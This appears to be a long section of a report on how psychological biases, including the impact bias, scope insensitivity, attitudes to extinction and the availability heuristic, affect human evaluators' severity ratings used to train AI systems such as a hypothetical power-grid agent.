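Some of the gap may come from how researchers word their questions. A forecaster who reads "How happy will you be a week after your team loses?" may take it to mean "How will you feel about the loss?" A week after the loss, a fan who is asked "How happy are you?", with no mention of football, answers about life in general. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, proposed that people can predict quite well how intensely they will feel about an event, and that this mismatch between the questions makes their forecasts look less accurate than they are. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, summarize the results as showing that forecasts were relatively accurate when the later question referred to the event and less accurate when it did not.

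Gilbert and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection in 1998. They asked forecasters about their happiness in general, so forecasters who failed to see that other things would be on their minds made a real mistake. They also ran laboratory experiments in which participants reported their feelings minutes after a bad event, when they could hardly have forgotten it, and forecasters still overestimated their distress.

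Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, argued that the later meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues left out many studies that contradicted it, classified studies badly, miscoded some, and averaged together conditions designed to produce opposite effects. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern remained after they made the recommended exclusions and corrections.

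The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. According to Wilson and Gilbert, Levine and colleagues accepted that people may overestimate how long their feelings last, and the dispute was mainly about how strong the feelings are at first. More recent studies still find the bias, but less uniformly than the early studies implied. Of the 21 results on negative feelings that Patel and Urry list from the last few years, 16 show overestimation, two show underestimation, and three show no error or no clear direction of error. Although this count ignores the size and quality of the studies, it suggests that overestimation is common but far from guaranteed.

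The ambiguity that Levine and colleagues identified can also arise in an evaluator's instructions. "How bad would two weeks without power be?" could mean how bad the outage itself would be, or how much worse people's lives would be a year later. Two evaluators who agree about what would happen could give very different ratings because they read the question differently. Developers can prevent this by stating which period and which people the question covers.

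### Wrong levels, better order

Whether such a gap matters depends on how developers use the ratings. Absolute accuracy is how close predictions come to the levels people later experience, while relative accuracy is how well they rank the cases. If someone predicts distress of 60, 80 and 95 out of 100 for three events and then experiences 30, 50 and 65, every prediction is 30 points too high, but the order is correct.

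A 2012 meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling found that people's forecasts in past studies tended to be inaccurate in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms. The same data can therefore make people look like poor forecasters or fairly good ones, depending on the measure used.

*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of accuracy outside the laboratory. In the first study, 209 people in Australia rated their feelings from 0 to 100 nine times a day for a week, and predicted each evening how they would feel the next day. They overestimated the next day's positive feelings by 2 to 3 points. They overestimated negative feelings by about 6 points compared with the ratings they gave during the day, but did not overestimate them compared with their own summary of the day that evening.

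Forecasts for a whole week were less accurate. Before the study began, participants predicted an average of about 40 points of negative feeling for the coming week, but their ratings during the week averaged about 24. At the end they remembered about 32. Moeck and colleagues describe the errors in their studies as small. That is fair for the next-day forecasts but less so for the weekly ones, which were off by about 16 points on a 100-point scale even though participants were predicting only a week ahead and knew their own routines.

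Each morning in the second study, 69 people named the event they least looked forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel. They overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants in both studies could tell which days or events would be worse than usual, but they predicted much larger differences than they later reported. When someone in the first study forecast 10 more points of negative feeling than was normal for them, they reported only about 2.5 more on average. Noise in the ratings probably explains some of this gap, but people may still be far off about how much worse a day will be.

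A shared error does no harm to the order of two outcomes only if it is about the same for both. Write the average rating of the first outcome from a large panel as *s*₁ + *b*₁ and that of the second as *s*₂ + *b*₂, where *s* is again the rating a fully informed judge would give and *b* the error all evaluators share. The difference between the ratings is

(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

If the evaluators rate everything 2 points too high, the second bracket is zero and the order is right. But if they rate a blackout 3 points too high and a steep, lasting rise in electricity prices correctly, they can get the order wrong. For example, if the true ratings are 6 for the blackout and 7 for the price rise, they will rate the blackout 9 and the price rise 7.

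Gilbert and colleagues found unequal errors of this sort. In one of their laboratory experiments, students received an unflattering verdict on their personality, either from a computer program, which is easy to dismiss, or from a team of skilled clinicians, which is not. Across these experiments, people got over a blow more quickly when they could explain it away, but forecasters expected equally lasting distress in both cases. So comparisons are least trustworthy when people would adapt to one outcome much more readily than to the other. (How a system learns from comparisons is a separate matter.)

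### Experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand

Most of these forecasts concerned familiar kinds of event. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot predict some experiences in this way. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they most care about. Her main example is becoming a parent. Someone deciding whether to have a child tries to imagine how life would feel with one and without one. According to Paul, they cannot do this properly, because they don't know what parenthood is like and because it will change their preferences.

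If she is right, this is a serious problem for hypothetical feedback. A national collapse would be new to nearly every evaluator, and it might well change what they value. A careful description would not help much, because it cannot teach evaluators what they could learn only by living through the collapse.

Mathony and Messerli tested the claim against existing data. They reasoned that if transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, forecasts about them should be less accurate than forecasts about ordinary events. They started with the 84 studies in Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis and excluded some, mostly because they had asked about particular emotions instead of happiness in general. This left 4 studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of other events, with 4,104 participants.

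They measured the gap between forecast and experience in standard deviations (Hedges's *g*). The weighted average gap was 0.71 for transformative experiences and 0.70 for the rest, a difference well below the 0.24 they had chosen as the smallest worth caring about. They concluded that the transformative nature of an experience does not cause the difficulty in forecasting it, since people are about equally wrong in both cases.

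This is a useful challenge to Paul, whose argument relies heavily on intuition, but it is weaker than its 5,030 participants suggest. The statistical test treated each participant as a separate observation, although everyone in a study was forecasting much the same thing. The result for transformative experiences therefore depends on four studies, and one unusual study could have changed it. Mathony and Messerli also decided themselves which experiences counted as transformative, and assumed that the two groups did not differ systematically in any other way. They ignored the direction of each error, so studies in which people overestimated misery counted the same as studies in which they underestimated it. The direction matters a great deal for a catastrophe, because an underestimate could lead an AI system to take the risk.

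Mathony and Messerli also acknowledge that they cannot tell how forecasters reached their answers. A forecaster might imagine the experience from the inside, as Paul has in mind, or rely on what others have said about it. They think the first is more likely. People who have never had a serious illness have usually known someone who has, and they can draw on that person's account. If forecasters often do this, the meta-analysis could be entirely correct about illness and parenthood and still provide little evidence about catastrophes that have never happened, because nobody can give a first-hand account of them.

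### Whose rating counts when patients and the public disagree

Serious illness allows a closer comparison, because many people have lived for years in conditions that others know only from descriptions. Healthy people generally rate life with a chronic illness or disability as worse than the people who live with it do. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) offers one explanation. When people estimate how happy a blind person is, they imagine how they would feel if they *became* blind, which differs from how someone else feels *being* blind. Focalism may also contribute, as when people think about the fear and suffering of an illness but overlook the benefits of treatment, support from others and a career they enjoy (*Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, 2024).

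*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared healthy people with kidney patients on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood several times a week. Both groups recorded their mood repeatedly during ordinary days. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy, but healthy people who imagined life on dialysis did not expect patients to adapt so well.

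People can also err in the opposite direction about the same illness. According to *Divergent directions of bias*, a 2026 paper on forecasting in younger and older adults, patients choosing between types of dialysis often focus on how well the treatment works and underestimate the burden of repeating it for years. Focusing on one aspect can therefore make an outcome look too bad or too good, depending on the aspect. People who have lived in one state of health can still mispredict what another would be like. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) found that patients with kidney failure overestimated how much a transplant would improve their quality of life.

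Health economists have to decide whose ratings to use. They commonly score a state of health on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health, then multiply the score by the years a person spends in that state. Suppose the public scores life on dialysis at 0.4 and patients score it at 0.6. A cure that replaces ten years on dialysis with ten years of full health is worth 6 healthy years by the public's score and 4 by the patients'. A treatment that adds ten years of life on dialysis is worth 4 by the public's score and 6 by the patients'. Using the patients' higher ratings therefore raises the value of keeping them alive and lowers the value of curing them.

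Supporters of using patients' ratings argue that patients know what they are rating. The case for using the public's ratings is partly political, since the public pays for the health service and anyone might need it. Some also worry that patients may report high well-being because they have lowered their expectations or given up things they once valued, and that a rating is incomplete if it leaves out this loss. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what treatments to fund, prefers values from the public.

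Measuring both patients' reports and the public's ratings would not settle the dispute, because many people think the view from outside captures something real and is not just a failed attempt to predict what patients report. The same dispute would arise after a blackout. A survivor who has grown used to rationed power may rate it as tolerable, while an evaluator who has never gone without may rate it as intolerable. It isn't obvious which of them is the fully informed judge whose rating *s* is supposed to represent.

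### Choosing on paper and choosing in earnest

Evaluators often choose between actions instead of rating outcomes, and people may choose differently when they believe the consequences are real. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested this with a version of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They told participants that five mice in a cage were about to receive an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse in another cage instead. Participants did not know that the machine would deliver no shock.

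Among people who believed the situation was real, 84 percent pressed the button. Among those who only read a description of it, 66 percent said they would. People were thus about twice as likely to choose not to save the five mice when the choice was hypothetical. Participants' answers to a set of traditional written dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button in the real situation, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision.

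Some people in this experiment would apparently have endorsed one action on paper and taken the other in person. This differs from rating a blackout 9 when the right answer is 7, because the error changes which action the person favors and not just how bad they think an outcome is. If developers train the grid agent on written dilemmas about which region to disconnect, it may learn choices that the same evaluators would not make in a control room. However, one experiment with mice and a supposedly painful but harmless shock cannot establish how people would choose when human lives are at stake.

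It is unclear whether a difference between hypothetical and real choices would be a fault in the feedback. People who act under pressure, with live animals in front of them, are not necessarily wiser than people who think the matter over at a desk. Developers may prefer the considered answer, but they would need a reason to, and they could not describe it as a prediction of what people would do.

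### Outcomes without survivors

All the forecasting studies need people who lived through the event to report on it afterwards. This is a problem even in mild cases, as with the Texas voters whom the researchers could not reach a second time. In a catastrophe, the people who suffer most are the least able to report. Suppose a blackout kills 2 percent of a town's residents, and a year later the survivors' average happiness is back to 5.3 out of 7, where it was before. Researchers who compared forecasts with these reports would conclude that anyone who had predicted a lower figure had overestimated the blackout's impact, because the average would leave out the dead. In the extreme case of human extinction, people can rate the outcome in advance, but nobody would be left to confirm or correct their ratings.

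Measures of happiness also miss much of what makes an outcome bad. Gilbert and colleagues cite research suggesting that even losing a child or being sent to a concentration camp affects long-term happiness less than one might expect. Few people would conclude that these events are less terrible than they had thought. A death is a loss to the person who died even if the mourners recover, and people who learn to live with a loss of freedom can still have been wronged by it. Mathony and Messerli found it difficult to tie happiness to value even for personal choices, because Paul holds that an experience can be worth having for what it reveals, even if it makes a person less happy. An evaluator who rates a blackout 9 out of 10 may be counting deaths, injustice and lasting damage to institutions, none of which a happiness scale measures.

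It would therefore be a mistake for developers to lower all severity ratings to correct for the impact bias. The bias concerns how people expect to feel after events they live through, mostly ones that leave the rest of their lives in place. Yudkowsky's observation that people can discuss the end of humanity calmly suggests that people may underrate the largest harms. If so, a discount based on studies of breakups and football games would further lower ratings that were already too low.

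## Do ratings of harm grow with the size of the harm?

An evaluator who rates a blackout that kills 1,000 people 8 out of 10 has only two points left for one that kills 100,000. The scale is partly to blame, since it has a top. But people can give similar answers even when the scale has no top, as when they name a sum of money. Scope insensitivity is a judgment of harm that grows far less than the harm does. If severity ratings have this fault, they are least informative about the very thing that separates a catastrophe from an ordinary accident, the number of people it hurts. (What such ratings do to a system trained on them is a separate matter.)

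### The bird study

The best-known evidence comes from a dispute over an oil spill. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, someone had to put a price on the damage, including the loss of wildlife that most Americans would never see. No market sets such a price, but economists can estimate it by contingent valuation, in which people read a description of a public good in a survey and say how much they would pay for it. Exxon hired economists to examine the method, and Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) published the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*.

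Researchers asked shoppers in the Atlanta area about wild ducks and geese that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. A proposed rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and households would pay for it through higher prices. The shoppers stated the most their household would agree to pay each year to prevent the deaths. One group read that about 2,000 birds died each year, another read 20,000, and a third 200,000. Each group also read what share this was of the 8.5 million birds on that migration route.

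| Birds saved per year | Share, as described | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The answers varied so widely that the study could have missed a modest increase. Each group had a little under 300 people, and a rough calculation from the spread of their answers suggests that the true gap between the smallest and largest program could have been as much as $37. The study would still have detected a doubling of the average answer, and the largest program covered a hundred times as many birds as the smallest. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

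He says a companion experiment gave similar results. It compared a program against small oil spills with one against all spills. The larger program included everything in the smaller one.

### Why the sums stayed flat

Yudkowsky's chapter repeats an explanation from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues. They propose that people who read about the ponds picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, whether the number of birds is 2,000 or 200,000, and that the feeling this gives them determines how much they would pay. An evaluator reading about a blackout might picture one old man in a cold apartment, however many people the description says have died.

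Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch also suggested that people who answer such surveys are buying moral satisfaction. They want to feel that they have contributed to a good cause, and $25 gives them that feeling whatever the size of the cause. This explanation applies poorly to severity ratings, because an evaluator who rates a blackout contributes nothing. If the wish to contribute were the only reason people neglected size, severity ratings should not have this problem.

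The numbers may also have been hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of ducks. The percentages were supposed to help, but a shopper could reasonably have thought that "much less than 1 percent," "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" were all small. If this is the right explanation, giving people something to compare the number with should help, though it might not help someone who pictures a single bird whatever the number is.

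### The economists' reply

Many economists blamed the survey. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different values to larger and smaller versions of a good. In 19 of them, much of the value came from things that people do not use themselves, such as distant forests or endangered species. One study concerned the number of road deaths avoided, which is closer to what evaluators of catastrophes have to judge.

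Carson also rechecked the claim that had started the argument, Kahneman's report in the 1980s that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that people would pay about 50 percent more for all the lakes.

In his view, the surveys that failed mostly had small samples, vague descriptions, or settings where people had little reason to pay attention, such as a shopping mall. He also pointed out that people may doubt the larger program would work. In a Kentucky study, respondents valued saving all of the state's horse farms less than saving 75 percent of them, probably because saving every farm sounded implausible. The oil-spill experiment had a similar flaw, because its program was supposed to prevent 90 percent of the damage from small spills but only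 75 percent of the damage from large ones.

This problem of belief seems especially serious for catastrophes. An evaluator who reads that a blackout killed two million people may doubt it and instead rate a smaller disaster that they find believable. Their severity rating then partly reflects how likely they think the event is, which they weren't asked to judge. Developers can tell evaluators to assume that the event happened exactly as described, but this may not work completely.

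### How much growth is enough?

Carson's studies show that people can respond to scope, but "significantly different" means only that chance would not easily explain the difference between the answers. With a large enough sample, even a tiny difference can be significant. Carson noted that the economic theory behind the test predicts only that people will pay more for more of a good, not how much more.

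Economists measure the size of the response with the scope elasticity, written here as β. Suppose the value *V* that people put on preventing a harm of size *N* follows

*V* = *k* × *N*^β

where *k* is a constant. If β is 1, a harm that is 100 times as large counts 100 times as much. If β is 0.5, it counts 10 times as much, and if β is 0.2, it counts about 2.5 times as much. At zero, size makes no difference. The means for 2,000 and 200,000 birds give a β of about 0.02, so people valued a hundred times as many birds only 1.1 times as much.

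β is also low in the data that Carson reanalyzed. Schkade and Payne had repeated the bird survey with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. When Carson removed the two largest sums, the mean payments rose with the number of birds, from $54 to $62 to $88. That increase corresponds to a β of only about 0.11, and it depends on which answers the analyst leaves out.

There is no agreement on how large β should be. In 1993 a panel advising NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the faults that would make a survey unreliable. Economists have argued ever since about what counts as adequate, including in an exchange over *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016).

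The most extensive count is in a 2017 book that BP funded after its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One chapter covers 111 studies of environmental goods that people value at least partly without using them. Of these studies, 54 percent failed the scope test, and the failure rate was higher after 2001 than before, although researchers had had years to improve their surveys. This result is much less favorable than Carson's list, which he compiled mainly to show that insensitivity is not inevitable.

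In *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, Whitehead (2024) disputes the count. He objects that the chapter leaves out studies in which the same person valued several amounts, marks as a failure at least one study that reported a pass, and suggests thresholds for an adequate β, 0.2 and 0.5, that have no objective basis. He discloses that he worked for the state of Florida on its case against BP. Companies that had spilled oil paid for much of the research on one side of this debate, and many economists on the other side worked for governments seeking damages.

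A smaller body of work involves neither litigation nor a pass mark. *Do contingent valuation estimates pass a "scope" test?* (Smith and Osborne, 1996) combined surveys on how much people would pay for clearer air in national parks. According to Carson, the amounts varied systematically with the size of the improvement. This is encouraging, but people can see clearer air in a photograph, and no photograph can show the difference between 20,000 and 200,000 deaths in a comparable way.

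Unlike severity ratings, willingness to pay is limited by a household's budget. A household that would give $80 to save 2,000 birds cannot give $8,000 to save 200,000, so its budget lowers β even if it cares about every bird equally. Severity ratings are limited instead by the top of the scale. Evaluators using a scale from 1 to 10 cannot represent a millionfold difference in deaths proportionally, so they have to compress it. If they all added one point for every tenfold increase in deaths, developers could convert the ratings back. But one evaluator may do this while another gives a 9 to anything terrible, and developers cannot tell from the ratings which method each evaluator used.

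Developers can test whether ratings grow with the size of the harm without knowing the true severity of a blackout. They can show one group a description with 1,000 deaths and another group the same description with 100,000, as Desvousges and colleagues did with numbers of birds. Equal ratings would suggest that these evaluators are not responding to the number of deaths in that description, which is more useful to know than an average over surveys about forests and lakes.

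### Psychic numbing

The American psychologist Paul Slovic applied similar ideas to human deaths in a 2007 essay on genocide. He argued that people fail to respond to mass killing because large numbers evoke little feeling, and called this psychic numbing. In the milder form of the idea, each further death adds less concern than the one before, which corresponds to a β between 0 and 1. Slovic also considered a more drastic form, in which concern begins to fall as the number of victims rises, so that people care less about many deaths than about one.

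Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people to judge programs that would provide clean water to refugees. People considered saving 4,500 lives more worthwhile in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000, so they were responding to the proportion saved. An evaluator who did this might rate 2,000 deaths in a small town as worse than 20,000 deaths spread across a large country.

That would be a mistake if severity means the number of deaths, but it might be defensible if severity includes damage to a community. A town that loses a tenth of its people may also lose its doctors, school and local government. But evaluators should be able to say that they are counting such losses, and the refugee experiment gives no reason to think that people had reasoned this way.

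The evidence is weakest for the claim that one identified victim moves people more than statistics do. In a well-known 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more money after reading about a single named girl than after reading figures about millions of hungry people. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found a very small average effect across such studies, a correlation of about 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 experiment with a larger sample and reported in 2023 that they found no support for the effect.

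Given these results, developers cannot rely on adding a named victim to make a description of a blackout more moving and raise its harm ratings. A single victim also gives evaluators no information about how many others there are. The results do not show that people are sensitive to scale, because an experiment that compares a story about one girl with a page of statistics does not test how people respond to 2,000 deaths as opposed to 200,000.

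### Judging outcomes side by side

People become more sensitive to numbers when they see two options together. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a secondhand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of about $24 if it was the one that looked new and $20 if it was the larger one. Those who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19.

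Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so it helps to have a second dictionary for comparison. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who reads about one blackout can easily react to a vivid detail, such as a hospital ward without heating, but has more trouble reacting to "12,000 deaths." If the next description has 400 deaths, the evaluator can at least compare the two numbers.

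Contingent valuation shows the same pattern. Carson reports that when the same person values several amounts of a good, researchers almost always find higher values for larger amounts. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, wrote in his foreword to the second edition of the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues that people who saw only one number of birds had a harder task than shoppers, who can look at the alternatives before deciding what to pay. Many economists have since turned to surveys in which people choose among several levels of damage.

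Kahneman was suspicious of such results because people who see two amounts may want to look consistent. They know they should offer more money for the larger amount, and can do so without knowing what either is worth. Carson answered with a survey about Mono Lake, a salt lake in California. People valued two successive rises in the water level highly but valued a third much less, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers. They were evidently considering the effects of the higher water, not just offering more money for more water.

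Comparing outcomes side by side mostly helps evaluators put them in the right order, without necessarily making the ratings more accurate in absolute terms. Suppose an evaluator has given 2,000 deaths a rating of 8 and then reads about 200,000. To be consistent, they only need to choose a higher rating, such as 9. The order is then correct, but the one-point difference is almost no guide to how much worse the second outcome is. Boyle notes that surveys based on choices are more sensitive to scope than older surveys but may overstate what people would actually pay by a larger amount.

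This makes the paired comparisons of RLHF better suited to questions of scale than ratings of one outcome at a time. The benefit depends on whether the two outputs show the size of the harm. An evaluator who compares two plans for the grid agent sees two lists of switching operations, and neither includes the number of deaths unless someone has worked it out. The methods that label single scenes do worse. With ReQueST's three labels, a state in which one person dies and a state in which a million die would both be labeled unsafe.

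### When everyone dies

Human extinction is at the top of the scale, and at first sight people seem insensitive to it too. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because humanity could recover from the first but would have no future after the second.

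Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They changed the 99 percent to 80 percent, to make recovery more believable, and did not specify the cause of the catastrophe. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 and 100 percent dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

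In the British sample, only 23 percent of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Someone who counted deaths correctly would agree with the majority, so the result need not reflect scope insensitivity. In a world of 8 billion people, going from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead means 6.4 billion deaths, four times the additional 1.6 billion in going from there to extinction.

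The answer changes only if people who would have lived later also count. Schubert and colleagues quote a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. If every lost future life counted as much as a death, the second step would be more than a million times as large as the first. Parfit and the majority therefore differ mostly in how much weight they give to future lives.

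The researchers gave other groups different versions of the question. They reminded one group to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed many people but not from one that killed everyone. In that group, 50 percent found extinction uniquely bad. Another group read that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness, and 77 percent of them found extinction uniquely bad.

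These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, and slightly more people did so after the reminder than in the original version. If all of them are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the gaps between the versions shrink but remain. The pattern was similar in an American sample, where 19 percent found extinction uniquely bad in the original version, 39 percent after the reminder and 67 percent with the very good future. Among Oxford students, who saw only two of the versions, that share rose from 37 percent to 77 percent.

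Schubert and colleagues thought that sympathy for the victims draws attention to the immediate deaths. To test this, they asked some people about a catastrophe that killed 80 or 100 percent of the world's zebras, and others about one that left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 44 percent for zebras and 47 percent for sterilization. In the United States, it rose for zebras, but the increase for sterilization was not statistically significant. The explanation is plausible, but sterilization should have been its clearest test, because it removes the deaths and keeps the loss of the future.

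People whose main cause was preventing such risks answered very differently. Of the 28 who saw the original version and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. If the grid agent's developers recruited evaluators from this group, they would get different feedback than they would from the public, even though both groups would have counted the deaths correctly.

### Likely enough to come first?

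Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked a more practical question: how likely would extinction have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority? In a sample of 185 Americans, the median answer was a 30 percent chance this century. The same people's median estimate of the actual chance was 5 percent. In China the median requirement was 40 percent and the median estimate 15 percent. (How such estimates compare with those of experts is a separate question.)

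If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, a 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 30 percent chance to 2.4 billion. People probably wouldn't set the threshold so high for any other public problem. Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing their minds.

The first was a comparison case, given to half of a sample of 1,000 Americans before the question about extinction. They said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This side-by-side judgment lowered the median probability that people required for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. Everyone then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five other causes, such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher numbers favor preventing extinction, the averages were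 0.64 with the comparison and 0.54 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The other attempt was a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value, which is the harm an event would cause multiplied by its probability. Participants worked through examples, including an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most understood the lesson, with 85 percent answering at least two of three practice problems correctly. But it had little effect on the chance of extinction they required, which had a median of 20 percent with the lesson and 22 percent without it, and it did not change their priorities. It unintentionally lowered their estimates of how likely extinction was, from a median of 12 percent to 5 percent.

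Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, but also that people may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or were already reasoning in roughly this way, so the result doesn't show that priorities ignore the size of the harm. How much a sensible person spends on a danger also depends on how much the spending would reduce it. Most participants agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, but they could still believe that another billion dollars would do more good in hospitals. Priorities are therefore a poor measure of severity, and developers who want to know how bad evaluators think an outcome is should ask them directly.

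### Error or disagreement

A rating can differ from what a developer expected because the evaluator made a mistake or has different values. More training or a better description might correct a mistake. Using them to change the evaluator's values is harder to justify, and calling those values a bias does not justify it.

Total deaths are an easy standard to check ratings of a catastrophe's severity against, but not the only one. Coleman and colleagues point out that some ethical theories treat extinction as bad only because of the suffering it would cause, while others treat the loss of humanity's whole future as one of the worst things that could happen. An evaluator who holds the first kind of theory has not overlooked anything by giving no weight to unborn generations. Two fully informed judges could disagree about how bad extinction is by a factor of a million, so there may be no single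 rating *s* to measure evaluators against.

For this reason, the two British results that Schubert and colleagues obtained with longer descriptions should be interpreted differently. One description added the fact that the future would be wonderful, and people who care about future lives should change their answer when they learn this. People in a separate sample had expected the future to be only about as good as the present, so the jump to 77 percent does not necessarily mean that the original group reasoned badly. It does suggest that few people reject the value of future lives outright.

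The reminder's effect is more troubling because it told people little they did not already know. Anyone can work out that extinction would leave humanity without a future, yet the reminder doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Some of them may have realized they had overlooked something that mattered to them, and others may have taken "please remember to consider the long-term consequences" as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. In either case, a few sentences changed how people judged the same outcomes, and no theory of what makes extinction bad is consistent with both judgments.

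Wording has similar effects on ordinary questions. Carson describes a 1951 experiment in which 82 percent of people agreed that something "should" be done to make it easier to pay medical bills, 77 percent that something "could" be done, and 63 percent that something "might" be done. Carson took this as good news because it shows that people read closely. It is also a warning for developers. If one contractor writes that a blackout "kills 90 percent of the population" and another writes that it "leaves 10 percent alive to rebuild," the difference between the ratings may come more from the wording than from the blackout.

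Some answers contradict each other regardless of what a person values. In the American sample behind the 30 percent figure, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But 71 percent of the same people thought the chance of extinction was lower than the chance they said would justify giving it that priority. At least 34 percent of the sample must therefore have given both answers. In another sample, people ranked reducing extinction risk sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

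Developers can find contradictions like these by asking the same evaluators about the same outcome in more than one way. Such checks won't show whether future generations should count, and if the instructions don't cover that question, each evaluator will decide it alone. Two people may both give the end of humanity a 10, one because 8 billion people have died and the other because no one will ever be born again. The reward model receives the same number from both, although they would disagree about how much risk to accept to save the last fifth of the world's population.

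## How well do people judge the likelihood of events without precedent?

When a country has never had a national blackout, an evaluator can't estimate the chance of one by counting past cases and has to rely on something else.

### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

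In one test, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with K are easier to think of, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

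Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of events that seem unique by making up stories that lead from the present to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, they think the event is impossible or very unlikely, and if one story is especially compelling, they think the event is probable. These stories tend to be too simple, because people find it hard to follow several factors that change at once, and a compelling story makes it harder to think of others. An evaluator who has pictured an ice storm bringing down power lines may never consider a voltage surge on a mild spring day. These ideas matter most for catastrophes without precedent, but they were the speculative part of Tversky and Kahneman's paper, and none of its ten experiments tested them.

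### Causes of death and the news

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, compared people's estimates with official statistics. They told one group that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked for the number of deaths from 40 other causes. These are some of the averages (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers):

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
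|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People knew roughly which causes of death were common, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. People with little information who guess somewhere in the middle will make the same errors, so availability isn't needed to explain this pattern. Causes with similar death tolls provide better evidence for availability. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, yet the average estimate for tornadoes was more than five times as high. Homicide and accidental falls also had similar death tolls, but people gave higher estimates for homicide. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimated sensational causes of death and underestimated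 undramatic ones.

People's estimates also depended on the number they read at the start. A second group, which was told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes of death, including 88 for botulism compared with the first group's 379. A figure in a developer's scenario, even for an unrelated hazard, could therefore shift evaluators' estimates.

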